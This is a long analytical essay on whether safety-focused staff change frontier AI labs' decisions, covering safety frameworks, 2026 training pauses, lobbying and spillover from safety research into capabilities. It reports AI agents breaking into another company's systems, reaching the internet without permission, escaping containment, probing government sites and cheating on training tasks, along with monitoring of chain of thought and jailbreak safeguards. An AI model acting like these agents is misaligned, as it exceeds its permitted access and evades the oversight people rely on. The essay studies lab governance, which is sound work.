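Someone who stays because rivals are careless should be able to say in advance what would make them leave or ask their lab to slow down. The condition might be that a rival adopts equally strict safeguards, or that their own lab drops a promise they had relied on. A possible test came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment in its safety framework, according to The Next Web. Staff who had previously named that commitment as a reason for working there, and then found a new reason to stay, would seem to be rationalizing, unlike those who left or had never relied on it. Few people put such conditions in writing,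 but a list of those who did would be useful.

Their attitude to rules that bind their own lab is also informative. In July 2026 staff at several frontier labs signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg and the Inquirer report more than 1,100 signatures, and Nolan more than 1,300. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic. Sincere believers in the argument ought to want this, and people who merely needed an excuse would have had less reason to sign. But the signatories give up nothing unless the government acts on the request. The harder test will be whether the same people support a particular bill that would delay a particular model.

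Deutscher quotes a test that the investor Azeem Azhar proposed for Anthropic as a company. If Anthropic believes what its researchers say about the risk of extinction, that risk should appear in the document it must file before selling shares. Companies list all sorts of remote dangers in these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so including extinction would prove little, but leaving it out would be hard to explain.

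A stock market listing could also help show whether money influences what staff believe. Once employees have sold their shares, they have less to gain from believing that their lab should stay in front. If many of them began to doubt this soon after selling, their financial stake had probably helped sustain the belief. Some, however, would have had doubts all along but been unable to afford to voice them until they sold.

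### Surveys and career records

Systematic measurements of lab employees' beliefs are scarce, and most of the available figures measure something else. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in general about the dangers of AI. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Nolan describes the 10% figure as close to Hubinger's. But Hubinger's estimate covers only the next ten years, while the survey's questions had no time limit, so he is more pessimistic than the comparison suggests. The July letter gives the number of people who signed, but not the number who saw it and declined. Someone could also sign it out of concern about jobs or cyberattacks without expecting extinction.

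People's careers are easier to check than their views. The MATS programme pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, and many of its alumni go on to work at labs. In 2025 Ryan Kidd, who helps run it, reported on 292 people who had finished before that year. He traced 242 of them through public profiles. About 80% of those were still working on AI safety, and about 10% were working on capabilities, only a handful of them at frontier labs. Even if all 50 people he couldn't trace had gone into capabilities work, the share working on capabilities would be about a quarter.

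That is a much lower rate of departure than in the surveys of law students, and it counts against the idea that most people who train for safety research soon end up building more powerful models. It is weaker evidence on whether labs absorb safety staff, because most of these alumni never joined a frontier lab and Kidd's categories depend on what people call their jobs. An alumnus on a lab's safety team who spends the year making a chatbot more obedient would still count as working on safety. Kidd also has an interest in showing that his programme succeeds, although others could repeat his analysis using the same public profiles.

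First-person accounts of joining a lab can record what someone believed before starting the job, which these figures do not. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote one in November 2025, as he was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's models. He put the chance that this kind of technology would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and he thought Anthropic might play an important part in such a disaster. He joined because he expected to do useful work there. Readers can compare his later statements with this account, which they cannot do for most of his colleagues.

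No published study appears to follow the same people from before a frontier lab hired them to several years afterwards. Such a study is feasible, since Chatman followed her auditors for about two years and Bliss followed his law students for longer. It would have to include people who turned down offers from labs, because opinions of AI are also changing outside the labs as the models improve, and people who left, because they may have changed least. A training programme would be a good place to start, because its staff meet participants before any lab employs them and could ask them the same question every year, wherever they went to work.

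## What have safety staff changed in what the labs do?

Nobody has tracked lab employees' beliefs over several years, but the labs' decisions are better documented. Labs publish and revise policies, announce budgets for safety work and occasionally stop training a model. For each decision, the important facts are who wanted it first, what the lab gave up for it and how long it lasted.

### The first safety frameworks

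Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of danger and set safeguards for each, much as biology labs do for dangerous germs. Anthropic was supposed to pause if a model reached a new level before the matching safeguards were ready.

The idea came mostly from people who feared a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, developed it in 2023 with a collaborator who later joined Anthropic to work on the policy full-time. The collaborator hoped that companies would hurry to build safeguards to avoid the embarrassment of missing a published standard, and that governments would later turn common practice into law. The idea was never meant to make one company pause alone for long. METR's first description of it allowed a company to continue if its rivals were rushing ahead, provided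 it admitted openly that continuing was unsafe.

OpenAI set up a Preparedness team in October 2023 and published its Preparedness Framework that December. Under the framework, OpenAI would grade each model's ability to help with cyberattacks, weapons and other harms as low, medium, high or critical, and could release a model only if the grade was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

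Governments also wanted these documents. Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind's framework appeared days before a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish one. Safety staff and their allies outside the labs can fairly take credit for the idea and the first example, but the summits better explain why so many companies with such different staff adopted it.

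Anthropic's framework did change how the company worked. In May 2025 the company could no longer make a good case that its newest model would be of little help to an amateur trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, so it activated the next level of safeguards. These had to withstand jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Researchers built filters, engineers ran them inside the product, and other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. METR's former collaborator, by then at Anthropic, believes the company would not have managed this without the framework, because so many teams with other priorities had to cooperate. This is an insider's view of a favourite project and deserves some caution, though it is more credible because the same person is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

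But shortly before it activated the safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees skilled enough to steal a model themselves. Anthropic writes the standard itself, so it can comply by changing what the standard requires.

Labs have kept publishing safety frameworks. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish one, so this no longer depends on staff persuading their lab to do it. The law still lets companies decide most of the content.

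### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

In version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It listed the safeguards it thought the whole industry should have but did not promise to wait for them itself. It also promised to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of all its models, including those it uses only internally, and to move towards outside review.

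Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would help nobody. The immediate problem was that the next levels of the old policy implied protecting models against theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. The employee who led the policy's revision saw no way to be ready in time without a pause that might last years.

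The old promise also put pressure on the people who assessed the models. If they found a model too dangerous, the company would have to stop, so everyone had a strong reason to hope they wouldn't. The employee who led the revision admitted feeling this pressure but did not think it had led anyone to make an unreasonable judgement. This is a serious argument against rules that a company would be very reluctant to trigger, but it also supports having outsiders do the assessment, which would have removed much of the pressure while keeping the promise.

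Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models' capabilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that alarmed people.

The employee who led the revision was METR's former collaborator, who had helped invent these policies and had argued for the change for about a year. METR's escape clause shows that the inventors of such policies already doubted in 2023 that a careful company should stop alone, so value drift is not an obvious explanation. But the revision also suited Anthropic's commercial interests exactly. The revision is one of the clearest cases of a safety-motivated hire changing a decision at a frontier lab, and it loosened a constraint. Whether it reduced risk depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise.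 The employee who led the revision doubted that any frontier company would slow down much on its own because of such a policy.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Safety researchers can't test their methods on large models without a lot of computing power, so OpenAI was promising the resource they most needed, which product teams also wanted.

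OpenAI never came close to giving its Superalignment team the 20% of computing power it had promised, according to about half a dozen people who spoke to Fortune in May 2024. They said managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote publicly that month that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team after both leaders left, ten months after announcing it.

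The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of what it would have later. A lab that had 100 units of computing capacity in its first year and tripled its capacity every year would have 2,700 units in the fourth. If it had promised its safety team 20 units, it could keep that promise while the team's share fell from 20% to 0.7%.

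Safety staff probably persuaded OpenAI to make the announcement. Sutskever was a co-founder with a seat on the board, and no law or public incident required OpenAI to name a figure. The announcement also helped recruitment, so it benefited the company even if the computing power never arrived.

Three years later, OpenAI did commit substantial computing power to a safety measure, using automated monitors to watch its most capable models during training and testing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the monitors use roughly 20% as much computing power as the models they watch. The similarity to the Superalignment team's percentage is a coincidence, and the two are percentages of different things. Managers could refuse the Superalignment team's requests for its share, but they must now provide computing power for monitoring if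 they want a training run to go ahead. OpenAI introduced that requirement only after its agents had broken into another company's systems.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their reinforcement learning work twice in 2026. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for succeeding. The first three rows of the table rely on the companies' own accounts, including Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

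| Lab and date | What stopped | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the tasks used in reinforcement learning | About a month | Staff and monitoring systems found more faulty tasks than they could fix |
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release; its largest planned run, separately | Two weeks; the largest run was still on hold on 26 August | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that a new model was dangerously good at cyberattacks |
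| Anthropic, August | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models; the riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks for the riskier tasks, some of which were still on hold on 31 August | Models gained access to real computer systems during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most advanced models | Announced on 25 September, over by 1 October | A model in training got around limits on its internet access |

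OpenAI's summer pause was expensive but covered only part of its work. The company reported great cost and delays to its research, and it moved staff from other work to safety and security. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI's policy team stressed that other research, other training and customer products continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) also describes a pause in only some aspects of training. In mid-August, experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached their highest level since records began in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The pause may still have been worthwhile because it delayed some of the riskiest work, but it doesn't seem to have slowed research as a whole.

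On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It reportedly began a new run two days later, so either this was a different run or the hold had ended by then.

Staff had seen signs of trouble well before the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the May finding was, and testing resumed. OpenAI didn't identify the team or say how hard the team had tried to raise the matter. Either its members warned somebody and had no effect until the agents had broken into another company, or OpenAI had failed to give them an obvious way to raise a warning.

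OpenAI then changed its rules on when staff must report a concern, who has to respond and who can stop a run. For the most serious alerts, the staff on call should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This requires anyone who wants to continue to prove that continuing is safe, whereas ethics staff at technology companies have usually had to prove that a product should slow down.

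The September incident was an early test. Monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (千龙网, 2026). OpenAI abandoned the training run and planned a new one with more alignment work. The response was much faster than in the summer, but a kill switch failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

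It is less clear why OpenAI extended the pause to all its most advanced models. TechSpot and 千龙网 date the incident to 20 September, five days before the announcement. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report published by KSL, dates it to 2 September, in which case the company carried on for three weeks before announcing the pause. The announcement also came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report published by KQED. Public embarrassment may therefore have mattered as much as the incident.

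The company promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and it resumed within a week. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes stronger barriers between its models and the internet. OpenAI had used its own best models to attack these barriers. It did strengthen its safeguards, but on 22 October, three weeks after training restarted, METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, as the Reuters report also notes.

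OpenAI's framework affected how the company handled Astra, the model that caused most concern, but did not stop it. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and it began monitoring all internal use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra was the first model to receive this rating, which led OpenAI to add stronger safeguards before release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic has some alignment problems* that the company was still about to release Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also said that it would rewrite the framework and insisted that the new measures were more than a reaction to the break-in.

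Another change is easier to connect with particular employees. On 28 September OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (*OpenAI's Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's programme on this kind of document. But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still writing the framework that would require them. If OpenAI delays a run because the documentation isn't good enough, Wang's work will have changed a decision.

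### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's August pause resembled OpenAI's. Both companies stopped the work they trusted least, strengthened their controls and restarted most of that work within weeks. Neither pause was the broad, lasting stop that campaigners want. Anthropic had previously argued that it would not immediately need to pause if it followed its own safety rules (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Mowshowitz thought the halt in reinforcement learning was probably much more expensive than the halt in testing.

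The April freeze is stronger evidence of staff influence, because it preceded the public incidents. Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them. Some tasks rewarded models for cheating, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach the model to hide its reasoning. The company stopped all changes for about a month while its monitoring and quality teams rebuilt the system. The teams flagged more than 10% of the tasks then in use, and the company restored those only after someone had fixed them. In February, it had already discarded three days of training on another model after noticing similar problems.

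In April, Anthropic's security team also began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Few other cases come as close to meeting the tests for a changed lab. Employees identified a problem, and the company gave up something valuable to fix it without being forced to by a public scandal. But Anthropic is the only source, and it described these measures in August, when it had a strong incentive to show that it had been careful all along. It also had commercial reasons to act, since better security protects valuable models and a model that cheats on its training tasks is often a worse product. The measures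 were also incomplete. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms and left flawed tasks in use. The security work largely overlooked tests run by outside organizations, and the July incidents happened in those tests.

Anthropic made an earlier and more expensive decision of this kind when it had few hires who could have influenced the choice. By its own account in 2023, it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the market. Anthropic released Claude the following March, saying the model was by then closer to what was already public. The founders' fears held the model back for about a year, but only while no rival had released anything similar.

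### Pacing the Frontier

In a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lab staff asked the US government for ways to pace AI development. The statement appeared a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The signatories warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

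The statement began with 1,134 signatures and gained more later. Lab leaders signed it alongside staff, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories from Google included Anca Dragan, its head of AI safety, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours. Stan mentions no such endorsement from Google or Meta.

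That support might show how far safety-minded staff had already persuaded their employers, or equally that the labs gave up little by backing the statement, since any limit would hold back their rivals too. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, went further in a personal comment and asked the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

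Some people in the industry credited the statement for the summer pauses. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who asked whether the pauses were a "success story" for the statement. The dates are evidence against this, at least for the first steps. OpenAI began stopping runs on 19 July, nine days before the statement appeared, and both companies tied their pauses to specific incidents. Roon then asked for action to be taken "proactively" next time, before anyone lost control of a model.

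The statement more plausibly influenced how the companies presented the pauses and what they asked for next. OpenAI used the word "pacing" in its August announcement, and Altman wrote that the company would "act unilaterally in the meantime" while the industry worked out shared standards, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Anthropic, which in February had withdrawn its own promise to pause, called at the end of August for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the whole industry's pace as soon as possible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the field needed predictable rules instead of improvised decisions.

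### Lobbying

Employees take some of the credit for OpenAI's turn towards state regulation, while the company attributes it to what it sees in its own technology. A critic of the change provides some evidence for the employees' account. This source, who is close to the Trump administration, complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. The source had nothing to gain by flattering the researchers, although blaming them may have been a way to belittle the company. A White House official disagreed about OpenAI, calling it an incredible partner.

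In an earlier attempt, staff pressure by itself was not enough. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and made developers of the largest models liable for some catastrophes. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, but OpenAI did not change its position, and the governor vetoed the bill. By 2026 OpenAI's employees had some new advantages. Salaries for the best researchers had risen sharply, the company's agents had broken into another company, and its executives expected some regulation to pass whatever they did. The later success, if it was the employees' doing, came when opposing every bill had become harder for OpenAI.

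Brockman's decision to drop his second donation to Leading the Future fits this pattern, since some researchers had publicly criticized the group. Curi also reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after its dispute with the administration. In both cases staff made executives' plans more troublesome to pursue, which is easier than persuading executives to adopt new ones.

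In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The protest was about military work and most of the protesters were not safety researchers, but it is among the clearest victories that employees of an AI company have won. Google removed the weapons commitment in February 2025, less than seven years later. By then the demand for military AI had grown, and many of the signers had presumably left.

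### Incidents, competitors and share listings

The planned share listings gave OpenAI and Anthropic another motive to pause. According to Nolan, each wanted to appear attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers went to a competitor. A company in that position would choose short, partial and well-publicized pauses, as both did in the summer. A listing could also make executives more cautious, since investors dislike lawsuits and scandals. The theory explains Anthropic's April freeze less well, because the company didn't give a full account of it until four months later, and a company seeking publicity would probably have done so sooner.

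Comparing these labs with others would help separate the causes. Meta also disclosed that its AI had carried out an unauthorized hack, according to ABC News, and its chief scientist signed the same statement as Anthropic's chief executive. Mills and Sabin describe pauses only at OpenAI and Anthropic. If Meta didn't pause, an incident alone isn't enough to make a lab do so, and something else about OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps their larger share of worried staff, led them to pause. But Meta may have paused without announcing it, and its incident may have been less serious.

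Incidents and safety staff can also both contribute to the same change. OpenAI's researchers had spent years developing methods of monitoring a model's chain of thought, and the company already used them on many training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. According to OpenAI, its present monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. After the break-in, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. The break-in explains why executives were willing to require this in August when they hadn't been in May, but without the earlier research they might have had to start by inventing a method.

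## Does safety research done inside labs speed up AI capabilities?

OpenAI's research on monitoring gave the company a way to catch misbehaving agents. Other safety research improves a lab's product or helps it build the next one faster. Critics of safety jobs consider this capabilities spillover a serious drawback, because a researcher who makes AI a little safer may also make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

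### How the spillover happens

A safer model is often easier to use, and therefore easier to sell. Few businesses would let their customers use a model that ignores instructions or insults people. Safety researchers' training methods and discoveries about how models work can also be used in projects unrelated to safety.

Safety researchers also write tests that developers then compete to score well on. Researchers designed GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine, partly for experiments on how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Labs later cited GPQA scores as evidence of their models' capabilities.

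A safety team may also help a lab just by existing. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen argues that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. A commenter replied that labs would get almost the same reputational benefit from less able safety staff. It is very hard to check who is right because nobody knows how many recruits would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

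### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Most of the argument about spillover from safety research into capabilities concerns one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a formula for the reward. That is easy for a video game with a score but very hard for a helpful answer. If the formula is badly chosen, the system may earn its reward by doing something nobody wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed learning the reward from people's choices instead. They presented the method as a step towards addressing concerns that AI systems would pursue objectives at odds with human values.

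Christiano and his co-authors taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback, without writing a formula for a good backflip. In their method, a person watches two clips of a game or a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate reward model gives each clip a score. If the scores are a and b, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is e^a / (e^a + e^b). With scores of 2 and 1, the prediction is about 73%. If people keep choosing the clip with the lower score, training adjusts the scores until the predictions match their choices. The robot is then trained to get high scores from the reward model, so a person has to judge less than 1% of what it does.

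Christiano (2023) recounts in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he wanted to use RLHF on language models by the first half of 2018, but an early prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017 with similar plans, started a larger team that finished its first language project in 2019. Christiano later took over the team and led it until he left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

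OpenAI's alignment team then applied RLHF to GPT-3, the company's largest language model at the time. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings.
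3. The researchers used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

They called the result InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the researchers had shown GPT-3 examples of what they wanted. The reinforcement learning for the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for the tasks their customers set, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a bigger model.

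OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict text, so it often failed to do what people asked even when it had the ability. RLHF mostly made existing abilities easier to use, so these comparisons don't show that the small model knew more than the large one. On several standard language tests, RLHF made the model worse until the team adjusted the training. But commercial value also counts as spillover, and RLHF added a lot of it. The method also made misuse easier, because InstructGPT generally followed harmful instructions too. When the researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size.

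OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release.

### Christiano and his critics

Christiano still defended his work on RLHF in 2023. He thought researchers needed a working basic method before they could study how it fails, and that more ambitious methods would use the same parts. One of these is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. He also thought RLHF had mattered little commercially at first, since training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. Once it mattered more, he thought, other people would have developed it. In a footnote he added later, he estimated that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped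 up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days, but he called this a wild guess.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and had brought AGI closer by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano put the effect of releasing ChatGPT at 1 to 4 weeks. Both estimates are for the whole release, but Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so by his estimate RLHF alone brought AGI closer by at least 4 to 8 weeks.

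Christiano and Habryka disagreed about whether ChatGPT needed RLHF to succeed. Christiano compared two earlier OpenAI models, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with RLHF, and thought the difference between them was modest. He attributed ChatGPT's success to its conversational format, easy access and a public that hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. Habryka later offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a counterexample. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and it behaved so badly in early 2023 that he called it economically unviable. But his belief about the training rested on another commenter's guess, and others in the discussion thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly.

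One participant suggested that RLHF mostly prevents a chatbot's bad answers and does little to improve its good ones. If so, comparisons of average quality understate the method's commercial importance, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries most about the worst things it might say.

Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about how soon someone else would have arrived at RLHF. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have come up with RLHF or something equally good. Habryka said that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF before ChatGPT except Anthropic, where many of the staff came from OpenAI. But DeepMind had also used it for Sparrow, a chatbot it described in September 2022, and one of that project's leaders, Irving, had come from OpenAI. All three labs therefore got the method from much the same small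 group, which makes it less obvious that RLHF was about to appear anyway but doesn't show how long an unconnected team would have taken.

Another reader of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* tried to use Christiano's defence against him, arguing that his work had achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and had done harm by speeding up capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefit. This is a good answer, but timing matters as much for the harm as for the benefit, because if RLHF arrived a year early, companies had an extra year to sell it as well as safety researchers having an extra year to study it.

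Christiano conceded that the extra time had been less useful than he hoped. He had expected methods such as debate to start working on fairly small language models, and he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Researchers might therefore have lost little by working on something else until others developed RLHF.

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

In the same discussion, Christiano said the big argument for harm was that safety-motivated people helped to train language models at all. The best example is the research on scaling laws. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and eight co-authors at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University reported that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing power they use. With the best division of resources, loss was roughly proportional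 to computing power raised to the power of −0.05, so each tenfold increase in computing power should cut the loss by about 11%.

The fall was only 11% for ten times the cost, but a lab could now predict the result before spending the money. Several of the researchers went on to found Anthropic, which has written that the same team led the effort to train GPT-3 and that these results helped justify it. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group at OpenAI had believed more strongly than most colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that scaling alone would not give them the right values.

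The group saw scaling as part of its safety work. Anthropic's founders have since said that they studied scaling because forecasts of AI progress would help people take safety seriously, and that they wanted bigger models because the existing ones weren't capable enough for RLHF. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, the founders list GPT-3 and scaling laws alongside several safety projects as work their early team was known for. So people worried about AI built GPT-3 deliberately, partly because they thought safety research needed a more capable model.

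Others might have built a model like GPT-3 soon afterwards. Google researchers with no particular safety aim had invented the transformer, the design GPT-3 uses, in 2017, and Alec Radford had trained OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018 in work unconnected to alignment. But GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and an organization without a forecast of the results would have had less reason to pay for such an increase. The scaling research probably sped up AI more than the early work on RLHF did, although any estimate of how much more would be a guess.

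### Published methods and findings

A lab's rivals can use whatever it publishes. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. But it puts RLHF and Constitutional AI in a separate category, "alignment capabilities". In Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a written list of principles. Anthropic acknowledges that such techniques are often economically valuable, and it cites Constitutional AI as an early example of AI speeding up AI research, because the method reduces the need for human feedback. A lab that withholds only capabilities research may therefore still publish some of the safety research that helps competitors most.

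*Let's Verify Step by Step*, which OpenAI published in 2023, shows that safety research can also improve capabilities. The researchers, who included Jan Leike and John Schulman, trained a reward model to judge each step of a mathematical argument instead of only the final answer. They thought this was safer because it rewards reasoning that people have approved. The method also improved accuracy. The reward model picked a correct solution from many attempts at competition problems 78% of the time, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers alone.

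Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has less obvious commercial uses, but its findings can also help improve capabilities. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came after it. Later that year Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues, working mostly at Stanford, used a test based on induction heads to learn why an alternative to the transformer performed worse. They then designed an improved version, and a small model combining it with the transformer predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same size. The Anthropic finding clearly contributed, though the designers might have thought of a similar test without it.

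Automated alignment research could have a much larger effect on capabilities. In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. A system that can design experiments, write the code and interpret the results for a safety project can do the same for a capabilities project, and a lab will be tempted to use it for both.

Surveys of the labs' papers suggest that companies prefer safety research they can use. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers on some subjects that they thought companies had little incentive to study, including how several AI systems might cause harm together. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025),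 Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from leading companies and universities. Companies increasingly studied alignment and testing before release, while attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, declined.

These patterns could mean that the labs are absorbing their safety researchers, but people who fear a catastrophe would choose to work on alignment and testing whatever their employer wanted. The surveys also can't include research that the labs kept private.

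### Safetywashing

It is hard to tell from a lab's safety scores how much of an improvement comes from safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how far such scores simply follow general capability. They use the title word for presenting an advance in capabilities as an advance in safety. Their method had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capabilities tests, covering subjects such as mathematics and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale.
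2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This gave each model a single capabilities score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety score, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A figure of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse order.

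For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. Their results included these:

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | It recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
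| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | It answers hard science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists jailbreaks that people wrote | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

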